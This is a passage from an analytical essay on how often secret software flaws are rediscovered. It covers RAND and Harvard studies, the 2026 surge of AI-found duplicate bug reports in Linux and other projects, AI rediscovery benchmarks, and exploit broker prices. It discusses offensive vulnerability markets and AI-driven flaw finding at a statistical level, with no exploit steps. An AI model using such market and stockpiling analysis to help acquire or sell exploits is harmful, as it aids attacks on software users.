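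The 5.7 percent figure therefore estimates how much of a stockpile of secret flaws is found by someone else in an ordinary year. For the chance that defenders will learn within a year of a flaw attackers have just found, 13.5 percent is a better starting point, and 21 percent is better still. The lag concerns these newly found flaws, so using the 5.7 percent figure makes exposure look longer than the records suggest.

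### What a single supplier's records can show

Nobody outside RAND can check the BUSBY data. Ablon and Bogart asked several groups for records but received them from only one, which had its own specialities and habits. They say their results apply only to collections like this one.

Some of the choices behind the 6.9-year figure bias it upward. A flaw counted as alive if nobody had mentioned it in public, even if a rival had found it and said nothing or the maker had fixed it without an announcement. The analysis also left out seven flaws that BUSBY had bought from other researchers and that later became public, because their birth dates were unknown. Those lasted only about 1.4 years on average.

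Other choices have the opposite effect. The 434 years exclude the time for flaws that programmers removed by accident and flaws in abandoned products, though outsiders had not found any of them for as long as anyone was looking. The published figures are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

People in the trade plan over shorter periods than 6.9 years. One exploit team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if an exploit stayed usable for at least twelve months. The team itself liked its flaws to die after about eighteen months, so that it could sell a replacement. These are commercial expectations, not measurements, but they fit the survival curve. One flaw in five dies within a year, so a buyer has good reason not to plan much further ahead.

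The developers' account of why exploits stop working fits BUSBY's records less well. Most of the developers interviewed said their exploits usually stopped working because the maker had changed the code, and only sometimes because another researcher had found the flaw. In BUSBY's records, outsiders had found more than three times as many flaws as rewriting had removed. Either BUSBY was unusual or the developers underestimated how often other people found the same flaws.

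None of the developers thought that a customer's use of an exploit had revealed one of their flaws, but they rarely know what customers do with their exploits. Rescorla's estimate of about a month before a secret leaks applies to flaws that attackers are using, while BUSBY's figures also include flaws that may have gone unused for years. A heavily used flaw could stay secret for much less time than the average.

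The average also hides how much depends on which kinds of flaw are popular with researchers. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used a flaw in how Windows handles fonts. After that became public, so many researchers looked for font flaws that almost none were left to find. Twenty-four of BUSBY's exploits used flaws close in the code to ones other people had found. By 2016, 13 of the 24 were dead, while 9 were still secret even though the maker had been patching nearby code. Ablon and Bogart write in one place that flaws found after 2008 became public faster than earlier ones, and in another that some of them lived longer.

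### Flaws that two people reported

For *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris went through defenders' bug trackers for four widely used products and counted the flaws that at least two independent parties had reported. They included only flaws rated high or critical, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
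|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

This table counts each flaw once, however many people reported it. Most of the repeated flaws had just one extra report, but about a fifth of those in Chrome and around 30 percent of those in Firefox and Android had more than one. One flaw had eleven extra reports.

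In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of repeat reports of a flaw came within about a month of the first. Chrome's were concentrated in the first week, and only 10 of its 195 came after more than six months. Android's took somewhat longer, averaging just under a month and a half.

This is partly what one would expect from a mixture of easy and hard flaws, and it resembles the heavy early losses in BUSBY's records. It is also partly a result of how repeats are counted. Nobody gains anything by reporting a flaw again once its fix is public, so Herr and colleagues could see repeats only between the first report and the fix. If Chrome's developers fix most flaws within weeks, nearly all the recorded repeats will fall within weeks too. For the same reason, the figures aren't really yearly rates, although Herr and colleagues sometimes describe them that way.

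The figures above come from the revised edition of October 2017. The original, published that July, relied on labels in the tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Many entries labelled as duplicates turned out to come from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, which can file the same report twice. Others were repeat reports by the same person.

For the revision, the authors checked Chrome's duplicates by hand. They counted a pair only if two different parties had found the flaw, and they left out flaws that never reached the stable version most people use. They also filtered the Firefox data again. The rates for both browsers fell by about three percentage points, Firefox's from 17.1 to 14 percent. They also dropped a thought experiment applying their rates to the stock of flaws held by the US National Security Agency (NSA), because nobody outside the agency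 knows how that stock differs from the flaws in a public tracker.

Herr and colleagues still counted cases in which ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, and an outside researcher found the same flaw. They argue that anyone can run a fuzzer, including an attacker, and that two parties who find the same flaw with similar tools have still both found it. This seems right for estimating exposure, where what matters is whether defenders find the flaws attackers have, by whatever means. But because ClusterFuzz searches Chrome's code all the time, these matches may be weak evidence of how often two people working separately find the same flaw.

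### What the trackers miss

A tracker contains only the flaws that someone chose to report, and it often misses the second report. In the best-known case, two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may release a fix within seven days, which leaves little time for a second report. The 3.5 percent for OpenSSL therefore reflects its record-keeping more than how often its flaws were found twice. Staff at Apple and Cisco said that flaws their own teams found and fixed might never be recorded.

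Counting only serious flaws probably lowers the rate as well. According to figures the bounty platform Bugcrowd supplied from its own records, its customers received repeat reports for 16.9 percent of the flaws in the most severe category, and for 28.1 and 25.8 percent in the next two.

Some errors go the other way. A bounty hunter may report a flaw under several names in the hope of being paid more than once, and the staff who merge similar reports have to judge whether two of them describe the same mistake. It is even harder to establish that two people found a flaw independently, because when a well-known researcher publishes a flaw in a product, others start looking there, and what they find is partly due to that publication. A Google employee extracted the Android data from a partly private system, so outsiders can't check those figures as thoroughly as the ones for Chrome.

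The rediscovery rate makes a large difference in practice. Google recorded 287 serious Android flaws in 2016. Someone else would also have found about 17 of them at a rate of 6 percent, or 63 at 21.9 percent.

### Two measures of different things

Herr and colleagues saw the RAND results shortly after they began circulating their own paper. They compared RAND's collision rate of 5.8 percent a year with their own range of 10.8 to 21.9 percent and concluded that RAND's was too low. They objected most strongly to RAND's figure of less than 1 percent in 90 days. But RAND's rate describes a whole stockpile of old and new flaws, while Herr and colleagues' figures count from when someone finds a flaw. BUSBY's records allow a closer comparison.

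| Measure | What it follows | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, collision rate | A whole stockpile, in a typical period | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Same records, constant hazard | One secret flaw in maintained software | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Same records, yearly table | A newly found secret flaw | not given | 21% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | A newly reported flaw | 9.5% | 10.2% |
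| Herr and colleagues, Android | A newly reported flaw | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Over a year, the gap between the two studies mostly disappears. BUSBY lost about the same share of its new flaws as Android's reporters duplicated, and a larger share than Chrome's reporters duplicated. Over 90 days a difference seems to remain, but the 3.5 percent comes from a model known to understate early losses.

The Harvard and RAND percentages are similar but measure different things. The Harvard data includes only the kind of flaw that people in the public community find, because one of them had already found each flaw in it. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws they could sell, in places where they hoped others weren't looking. The second finder also differs. In a bug tracker it is another person willing to report the flaw before the fix comes out, and in the RAND study it is anyone who makes the flaw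 public, however many years later.

The RAND comparison is more useful than the Harvard data for judging exposure, because it starts with privately held flaws and measures how often the public later finds them. The Harvard data are better evidence of how often people searching the same popular code find the same flaws. They give some support to Claudia d'Antoine's view that exclusivity is weak in heavily searched software, since even before AI a tenth to a fifth of serious flaws in Chrome and Android had a second finder within months. BUSBY's long-lived flaws fit Ondrej Vlcek's idea of a tail of flaws that only a few searchers can reach.

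Neither study measures how often two attackers hold the same secret flaw, which is what governments would most like to know when they decide whether to disclose one. Ablon and Bogart used overlap with publicly disclosed flaws as a substitute and called the assumption behind it weak. Rival agencies might overlap more, because they want the same targets and use similar methods, or less, because each tends to stop searching a product once it has a few working exploits for it. One research team claimed that others independently found one of its flaws less than once a year, but we can't calculate a rate from that without knowing how many flaws the team held.

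The only direct evidence comes from 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools that had belonged to the NSA. Herr and colleagues count five serious flaws in the leak. Other attackers had already found and used one of them, and the software's maker had then patched it. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, but they warn against relying on it because nobody knows what share of the agency's collection leaked or how typical the leaked part was.

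Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap they found was low partly because public bug hunters relied on fuzzers while private teams read code by hand. One researcher advised exploit developers to search the parts of a program that are "the most annoying". If that is why the secrets lasted, AI that reads code cheaply and without tiring, as Thomas Ptacek describes, would make such flaws easier for others to find.

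## Whether AI makes it common to find the same flaw twice

Before AI, exploit developers could keep a flaw secret for years by searching code that others found too dull to examine. In 2026 anyone could search that code with one of a few strong models, and the maintainers of Linux and other open-source projects began to get the same report from several strangers. If defenders are also finding the flaws that attackers hold in secret, the exposure part of the lag is shrinking. There is good evidence that duplicates have become common, but nearly all of it concerns flaws that somebody chose to report, in code that anyone can read.

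### Why searches overlap more than they did

Many more people are searching for flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review by the US standards agency NIST and universities in France and the United States, counted the finders credited in public records of new flaws. It found 10,326 for January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70 percent of the credits went to first-time finders. More searchers make it more likely that the same flaw is found twice, even if each searcher will probably fail. If one search has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one search finds it is 18 percent with ten searches and 87 percent with a hundred.

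The searches have also become more alike. People who read code by hand bring different training and hunches to it, while people who give the same model a similar prompt tend to get similar guesses about where the mistakes are. Let p be the chance that one search finds a given flaw, and suppose that p differs from flaw to flaw. The chance that a second search repeats a find made by the first is then

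average of p + (variance of p ÷ average of p)

where the variance measures how widely p differs between flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a search finds ten of them on average. If all the flaws are equally hard, the second search repeats one in ten of the first search's finds. Now suppose that ten of the flaws are easy for the model, with an 80 percent chance each, and the other ninety are hard, with about a 2 percent chance each. A search still finds ten on average, but the second search now repeats 64 percent of the first one's finds.

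A shared model makes it common to find the same flaw twice because the same flaws are easy to find for everyone who uses it. Other flaws stay hard for all of them, so AI could make rediscovery routine for most flaws and still leave Ondrej Vlcek's "tail" of exclusive flaws in place.

Some maintainers feared a third cause, that a model might learn about a secret flaw from the people working on its fix and then reveal it to others. The developer Greg Dahlman thought this unlikely, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* (LPE, or local privilege escalation, lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine). He pointed out that Linux embargoes last at most 14 days, and companies take far longer than that to train a new model. His objection seems sound for short embargoes, but it doesn't address the case where two people find the same flaw by running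 similar searches.

### What the maintainers saw

In remarks that Willison quoted in April 2026, Willy Tarreau said that duplicate reports now reached the Linux kernel's security list every day, which had "never happened before". Tarreau is a developer who handles reports on the list, which covers the core of the operating system. He said the duplicates came from people using the same or slightly different tools. About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. That rose to perhaps ten a week over the following year, an increase Tarreau attributed entirely to worthless reports written by AI. From January 2026 the list received five to ten reports a day, and most of them were correct.

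More duplicates would have appeared even if the searches had not become more alike. Two or three reports a week make about 11 a month, or 55 possible pairs. Five to ten a day make about 225 a month, or some 25,000 pairs. A rise from no duplicates to daily ones is therefore consistent with growth in the number of reports alone. The cause matters little for how long a flaw stays exposed, since a second finder has become more likely either way.

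At the end of April, Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation started the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on oss-security, a public mailing list for people who handle flaws in open-source software. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws under embargo. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) agreed, and later argued that if a second honest researcher uses the same tool, the project gets a duplicate report, but if a criminal does, attacks begin while the maintainers are still keeping the flaw secret.

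Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote in the thread that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue to his team before its embargo ended. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, replied that different groups were sending the kernel team the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix.

The kernel's duplicates arrived within days, which makes his observation more useful than a larger number collected over months. A project that falls behind on repairs leaves more time for repeat reports, so it will collect more duplicates even if nobody is searching any faster.

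Douglas Bagnall (2026) gave the only rate in the thread. He works on Samba, which lets other operating systems share files with Windows machines, and thought that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs had more than one reporter. That is well above the 10.8 to 21.9 percent that researchers found in the Chrome and Android trackers before AI, but it is one developer's impression. He did not say what period it covered, and Samba's rate before AI is unknown.

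Bagnall added that the invalid reports did not repeat, because each was wrong in its own way. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk, found something similar. Language models searched small JavaScript programs five times under identical conditions. When a model found a flaw that Snyk's own scanner had also flagged, it found the flaw in all five runs 85 percent of the time. Of the models' other reports, 14 percent appeared in all five runs and about half appeared once. Some of those one-off reports may have been real flaws that the scanner missed, so the test can't show that all of them were wrong.

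ROI AI (2026), a company posting from its sales address, disputed the thread's claims about duplicates. It wrote that it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and that nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a third of valid reports were duplicates, the chance of a dozen without one would be less than 1 percent. If 12 percent were, the chance would be about a fifth. Bachmeyer answered that many projects now discard AI-written reports without replying, so the lack of complaints was weak evidence. He trusted the people who enter the reports into a tracker.

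In mid-May Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator and lead developer, complained that the flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed "enormous duplication" (GamingOnLinux, 2026), which he attributed to researchers running the same tools on the same code (Tom's Hardware, 2026). By November, according to Lbath and colleagues, the kernel's developers were asking people to treat any bug found with a language model as public. Since they changed their rules, the maintainers presumably believe duplicates are common, but none of them has published a count that outsiders could check.

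### Dirty Frag and PHP2Shell

Several people found the same Linux flaws that spring. SANS Internet Storm Center credits the first, Copy Fail, to the security company Theori, which disclosed it on 29 April. Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two related flaws, together known as Dirty Frag, to the kernel's security team on that day and the next. Commentators soon repeated that another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, had reported one of them only nine hours after Kim, and took this as a sign that AI had made long embargoes useless.

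The nine-hour figure comes from a timeline that Reconix reconstructed from Kim's write-up and the public archives of the kernel's mailing lists. The timeline lists Chen's report as independent, but the record doesn't show that AI caused the coincidence. Theori had published Copy Fail the day before, and Kim described his flaws as members of the same family, so researchers already had a strong hint about where to look, as they had with image-handling code in 2004. A proposed fix for the flaw Chen reported also went up on a public list that same day, and anyone strictly counting rediscoveries would have to rule it out as a source.

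The embargo was supposed to last until 12 May. On 7 May a developer called Trevor published another exploit, Copy Fail 2, and Kim disclosed Dirty Frag early, before all the fixes were ready. Trevor told iTnews that the flaw was visible in a public change to the code, that they had not known about the embargo, and that they had used no AI. Copy Fail 2 has the same identifier as the flaw that Kim and Chen reported. Chen's report therefore counts as a rediscovery, while Trevor's exploit counts as a failure of repair because Trevor worked backwards from a fix.

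Jericho (2026) points out in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that independent finders also broke embargoes long before AI, though he thinks the risk is now much greater. A case from October 2026 supports him better than Dirty Frag does. According to The Hacker News, researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI found and reported PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites. Lbath and colleagues note that the three reports came within six weeks and that attackers were trying to exploit PHP2Shell before the embargo ended. The attackers may have found it themselves or learned of it from a leak. Either way, defenders did not get a fix out before the first attempts, even with three separate finders.

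### A contest between private holders

Neither 2017 study could show how often two people know about the same secret flaw. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, comes closer to showing this. Contestants keep their exploits secret until they demonstrate them on stage, and the organisers call an entry a collision if it relies on a flaw that someone already knows about.

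Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports collisions for several AI products at the May contest. Two of the four teams that attacked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, collided with flaws found earlier in the event, as did one of the four that attacked Nvidia's Megatron Bridge. One of the five teams that attacked OpenAI's Codex had a collision, and neither of the two that attacked the coding tool Cursor did. In total, four of these fifteen entries had collisions. Every contestant the author interviewed had used a language model at some stage, and many had used a coding agent to look for the flaw.

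Browser entries were also affected when a researcher, whom the organisers had turned away for lack of room, reported a Firefox exploit to Mozilla, the browser's maker. The fix "ended up knocking out other Firefox entries", the contest's spokesman Dustin Childs told Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026). The other contestants must have relied either on the same flaw or on code that the fix altered. Firefox is among the most closely examined programs in the world, so researchers can privately find the same flaws in it as well.

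Contestants choose from a short published list of targets, which makes collisions more likely. Rival agencies may also share targets, so the contest may be a fair guide to how much their stockpiles overlap. There is no comparable rate from a contest held before AI, and fifteen entries is a small sample. Childs also drew an opposite conclusion from the record number of submissions, that strong researchers were still finding bugs that AI reviews had missed.

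### Giving a model a flaw somebody else has found

A more controlled way to measure rediscovery is to restore the vulnerable code for a flaw that one party has already found and see whether a model finds it again. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) did this in *HoF-Bench* with 95 flaws that the company AISLE had found with its own AI system in eight open-source projects. They gave ten small, cheap models the vulnerable code and told them which files to examine, but not what was wrong. Each model made four passes over the code, and a stronger model judged whether a report described the same mistake, with the same cause and effect.

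The best single model found 65 of the 95 flaws, and all ten together found 84. Over its four passes, the average model found 54 percent of the flaws. If the models had succeeded independently of one another, the chance of all ten finding a given flaw would have been about 1 in 500, and the chance of all ten missing it even smaller, so one would expect neither to happen even once among 95 flaws. But all ten models found 21 of them, and all ten missed 11. Searches overlap because some flaws are easier to find than others, and the programming language accounts for much of that difference.

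| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Found by at least one model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 19.5 | 24 | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 16.5 | 24 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 14 | 36 | 9 |

A cheap model given the right file would very likely have found a secret flaw in a JavaScript web application. Flaws in C, the language of much of the internet's older infrastructure, were harder to find again, but at least one small model still found four in five of them.

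A single pass found 68 percent of the flaws that the same model found over four passes. Four passes split among the four best models covered 68 flaws on average, while four passes by the best model alone covered 65. Mixing models helps, but less than one might expect if they had very different strengths.

Vlcek, writing for the same company, relied on the observation that different tools return lists of flaws that barely overlap. Simecek and colleagues found a great deal of overlap once they told the models which files to read, so the low overlap Vlcek saw may be partly due to the tools searching in different places.

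The test favoured the models in three ways, though. They were given the right file, which removes much of the work. An AI system had already found every flaw in the set, so the set excludes any that only a person would notice. The flaws were also public before the test, so descriptions of some could have been in the models' training data. However, much stronger models were available.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on harder flaws and reported a much lower rediscovery rate. It used six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and again told the models which file to search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few to give a precise rate, and AI companies have released much stronger models since May. Still, the test shows that people using publicly available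 models at the time would often have missed a flaw that the best restricted model had found.

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracks how the cost of finding one flaw fell as AI models improved. Xint, which belongs to Theori and sells AI tools for finding flaws, tested seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The flaw was absent from their training data, so no model could have recalled it from training. The best of the early attempts ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

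Xint sells such searches, so it gains from showing that they are cheap, and one flaw can't represent all flaws. Xint also knew that the flaw was there, while an attacker who didn't would have to pay for all the searches that found nothing. Xint dates the failed attempt to May in one place and to eight months earlier in another, so how fast the cost fell is somewhat uncertain. The change from failure to success at $4.24 is still too large for these caveats to erase.

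If other flaws follow the same course, how long a flaw has stayed secret is a poor guide to how much longer it will, because each new model can search all the old code again with different abilities. A flaw that no public model could find in the spring may therefore become easy to find in the autumn.

### What duplicates can't show about secret flaws

An attacker with ten secret flaws can run the same cheap searches over the code with public models, immediately use the flaws the models find, and save the rest. The saved flaws would be much less likely to be rediscovered than data from any bug tracker suggests, at least until the next model comes out. Reported flaws aren't filtered this way, because bounty hunters have no reason to hold back easy finds.

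Closed software is a second gap in the evidence, because outsiders can't read its source code, though its maker can still search it for flaws. Lbath and colleagues found that the records that makers and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while those from third parties such as bounty programmes rose 1.6-fold. They conclude that the owners of code have gained most from AI so far. An attacker with a secret flaw in a closed product now has to worry mainly that the maker's own security staff will find it, and they may not file a public duplicate if they do.

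Old flaws that have been publicly reported are the closest public proxy for the flaws that stockpiles keep secret for years. Lbath and colleagues counted 6 to 11 times as many reports per month of serious flaws at least ten years old in the second half of 2026 as in 2025. Their figures cover Linux, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Some of those flaws may well have been privately known before they were reported, but nobody has said so. Outside the Linux kernel, the flaw's age is known for only 2 to 3 percent of records, and most of the increase followed the rise in reports of every kind.

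These counts don't include flaws in abandoned products or expensive phone exploits, which their holders rarely report. Both kinds could stay secret for as long as they did before AI.

A government agency or exploit company that holds a stockpile of secret flaws could settle much of this by running current models over the exact software versions those flaws affect, then publishing only the share the models found and what the search cost. HoF-Bench is the nearest public equivalent, but its flaws came from an AI system and were already known. The holder could also repeat RAND's method. At the old rate, about 21 of 100 newly found flaws would become public within a year, give or take about four by chance. If AI had doubled that rate, one year of records would be enough to detect it.

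Researchers without access to secret flaws could test this with flaws that attackers were caught using. They would give the unpatched software to a model whose training ended before anyone published the flaw. Google's yearly lists of zero-days would supply dozens of cases, many of them in closed products. Each would once have been a real secret, though the sample would lean towards flaws that defenders caught.

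Anthropic already holds records that could show how often others find the same flaws in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. Its count of confirmed findings includes flaws that it later learned others had already reported, but it doesn't count these separately. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the totals fell that month partly because many findings duplicated the company's own earlier ones. VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws and their exploitation, noticed that some makers had released fixes before Anthropic reported the flaws. Those makers may have found the flaws themselves, or another researcher may have found them first, as AISLE did with a flaw in OpenSSL. Counting such cases separately would give a duplicate rate for hundreds of projects.

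The same dashboard shows how outsiders could check a stockpile without seeing the flaws in it. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. The code reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the description is public, anyone can confirm that it matches. An agency could publish a dated hash for each secret flaw and release the description after the flaw had become public some other way. Outsiders could then work out how long each secret had lasted and how many remained. The drawback for the agency is that the number of hashes would show the size of its stockpile.

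## What exploit prices reveal and what they hide

A secret flaw is worth more to a buyer the longer it is likely to stay secret. If AI were making secrets short-lived, buyers should be paying less, so exploit prices offer a way to study exposure without seeing the flaws. Ondrej Vlcek reasoned this way when he took the rise in top offers as evidence that AI had not made the best flaws common. His argument assumes that the published figures are close to what buyers pay and that they depend mainly on secrecy, and both assumptions are doubtful.

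### The advertised prices

Brokers' own price lists make up most of the public record. Zerodium, an American broker that opened in 2015, was the first to publish a full list. Its best-known rivals are Crowdfense in Dubai and Operation Zero in Russia. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which accompanies an essay by Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, compiles their offers. The highest offers are for exploit chains that take over a phone completely, usually without the owner doing anything.

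| Date | Broker | Target | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $500,000 (briefly $1 million) |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android | $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $20 million |
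| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Phone, by text message | $9 million |

Part of the rise comes from comparing different firms' prices. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, a study by Trend Micro's business arm, surveyed broker lists in early 2026. On its last known list, Zerodium still offered $2 million for an iPhone exploit, the same as in 2019. The firm appears to have closed in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Crowdfense's top iPhone offer rose from $3 million to $7 million in five years, about 18 percent a year. A 2022 paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods analysed brokers' public lists and measured a rise of about 44 percent a year, as the compilation reports it. Prices therefore seem to have grown fastest early on.

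Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024, and TrendAI found the same offer in early 2026. ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, also from 2026, gives the same top figure. AI became much better at finding flaws in those two years. Either that had not changed what Crowdfense expected to pay for an iPhone exploit, or nobody had updated its price list.

The top offers also apply to very few deals. Crowdfense's 2024 programme had a budget of $30 million, enough for four iPhone chains at the full price. By comparison, a leaked US budget for 2013 gave the National Security Agency $25.1 million to buy software flaws in secret, which paid for an estimated 100 to 600 exploits at the prices of the time.

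In 2023, Operation Zero raised its top offer a hundredfold to $20 million, which the compilers treat as a marketing announcement. They also write that the firm's founder cut the offer to $2.5 million in August 2025. That cut is uncertain, because the article they cite is about a new startup that was offering $20 million.

### What buyers have paid

The compilation grades price evidence on eight levels, listed here in descending order. The top four, the only ones that count as confirmed transactions, are sales confirmed in court, leaked invoices, government disclosures and reporting with named sources. The lower four are anonymously sourced reports, brokers' public offers, asking prices on criminal forums and industry estimates. By this standard, every figure in the table above is an offer that may never have led to a sale.

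AI research agents did much of the sorting, which is less reliable than the grading. The table of court-confirmed and government-disclosed sales has 26 rows, but these include an offer the seller turned down, a jury's award of damages against the spyware company NSO, and a $2 billion Indian arms package that contained spyware. Only one row gives a court-confirmed price for exploits themselves.

That row concerns Peter Williams, a manager at the exploit-making arm of the American defence contractor L3Harris. He stole eight exploits from his employer and sold them to the broker Operation Zero for $1.3 million, or about $162,000 each. ForkLog gives the same number and price. SecurityWeek reported in February 2026, when the United States sanctioned Operation Zero, that Williams had been jailed.

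The compilers divide Operation Zero's $20 million offer by the $162,000 Williams received per exploit on average, and conclude that the advertised ceiling was 124 times the real price. That comparison is unfair to the broker because the $20 million was for a complete takeover of a phone, and the compilers don't identify what the eight exploits attacked. Williams was also selling stolen exploits, which left him little room to bargain. The compilation mentions a $35 million valuation of the same eight exploits, 27 times what Williams received for them.

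Another confirmed sale shows how loosely price is tied to the flaw. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller sold a Linux flaw to a US agency for $50,000. The agency had offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on one particular version of Linux, and another agency had offered $10,000, though the flaw was equally secret in all three cases.

The best set of real exploit prices comes from emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. Readers can compare these prices with the price list that Zerodium published that November.

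| Exploit | Hacking Team paid | Zerodium offered in November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a Windows computer already entered | $95,000 (exclusive) | $50,000 |
| Adobe Reader | $80,500 (exclusive) | $80,000 |
| Adobe Flash | $39,000 to $45,000 (non-exclusive) | $80,000 |

The two exclusive sales were at or above Zerodium's list prices. This fits badly with the compilation's rule, which it credits to Dellago and colleagues, that deals close at 30 to 70 percent of the advertised ceiling. But the products may not match exactly, and Hacking Team bought from intermediaries whose prices included a margin. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) cites two former brokers who put their commission at 15 to 17 percent.

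Ablon and Bogart also noted, in their 2017 RAND study, that one firm's prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list. A 17 percent commission can't account for a gap that wide. A published offer may therefore overstate what a researcher receives and still understate what the final customer pays. As the compilers acknowledge, all the confirmed prices come from deals that somebody leaked or prosecuted. They leave out buyers who kept their purchases quiet and may have paid quite different prices.

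### The link between price and secrecy

Suppose access through a flaw is worth v a year to a buyer while the flaw is secret, and nothing afterwards. If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance that the flaw is still secret after t years is e^(−h × t), as in RAND's model. The buyer also prefers money now to money later. At a discount rate of r, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth e^(−r × t) today. Adding up the value of access over all future years gives the most the buyer should pay:

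maximum price = ∫ v × e^(−r × t) × e^(−h × t) dt = v ÷ (r + h)

where the sum runs from the day of purchase onwards. The hazard therefore works like an addition to the interest rate. The table takes v as $1 million and r as 10 percent.

| Yearly hazard | Average time secret | Most a buyer should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059, from RAND's stockpile rate of 5.7% a year | 17 years | $6.3 million |
| 0.145, from RAND's individual flaws | 6.9 years | $4.1 million |
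| 1.18, twenty times the first | 10 months | $0.8 million |
| 12 | 1 month | $83,000 |

A twentyfold rise in the hazard cuts the maximum price by a factor of eight. If buyers always paid the maximum and nothing else changed, AI could hardly erode secrecy that much without prices collapsing.

By the same formula, better secrecy could explain only part of the rise in phone prices. The top iPhone offer went from $1.5 million in 2016 to $7 million in 2024, a factor of 4.7. If the hazard started at 0.145 and fell to zero, so that every flaw stayed secret forever, the maximum price would rise from v ÷ 0.245 to v ÷ 0.1, a factor of only 2.45. Something else must therefore have raised the price by a further factor of about two or more.

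A government might discount the future less heavily. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, better secrecy could explain the whole rise in prices only if the average flaw stayed secret for more than a century. Nobody in the trade describes flaws staying secret that long. According to ForkLog, Apple and Google shortened the life of phone exploits in these years by updating their software faster.

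Prices and the hazard could both have risen if access became more valuable. If access to an iPhone was worth ten times as much in 2024 as in 2016, an offer of $7 million is consistent with a hazard of 0.43, three times the starting figure. Prices could have risen nearly fivefold even if flaws stayed secret for only a third as long.

Vlcek's argument still has some force at the highest prices. A buyer who pays $7 million for an exploit chain that will probably last a month must think that access is worth about $85 million a year. Few targets are worth that much, so regular sales at such prices would suggest that the best phone exploits last much longer than a month. The public record contains offers at that level but no confirmed sales.

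### What else pushes prices up

Hardened phones are the most obvious cause of higher prices. Their defences don't appear in the formula because they affect the seller. When few people can build an exploit chain, a seller has little competition and can charge close to the buyer's maximum. When many people can build one, competition drives the price towards the cost of the work, however long the flaw will stay secret. In 2019 Zerodium offered more for an Android exploit than for an iPhone one for the first time, which the compilers took as a sign that Google had made Android much harder to break into.

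Demand has grown as well. Lawfare notes that many American agencies have a legitimate interest in hacking tools but lack the size or skills to make their own. A broker who sells the same exploit to several of them can earn up to the total of what it is worth to each. DeSombre Bernsen found that American buyers favour large contractors and demand extreme accuracy and stealth, which pushes spending towards the most expensive exploits. Chinese agencies put resources into prolonging an exploit's life and go on using it as an N-day. Because access is still worth something to them after the flaw becomes known, a shorter period of secrecy reduces the exploit's value to them by less than the formula implies.

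Top customers buy a chain together with a contract to keep it working as the phone's maker changes the code. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month. If the contract obliges the seller to replace a chain that stops working, the buyer no longer bears the risk of exposure. The most the buyer should pay is then v ÷ r, which is $10 million on the figures above, compared with $4.1 million for the exploit alone. As flaws become shorter-lived, buyers have more reason to want such a contract, so headline prices could rise.

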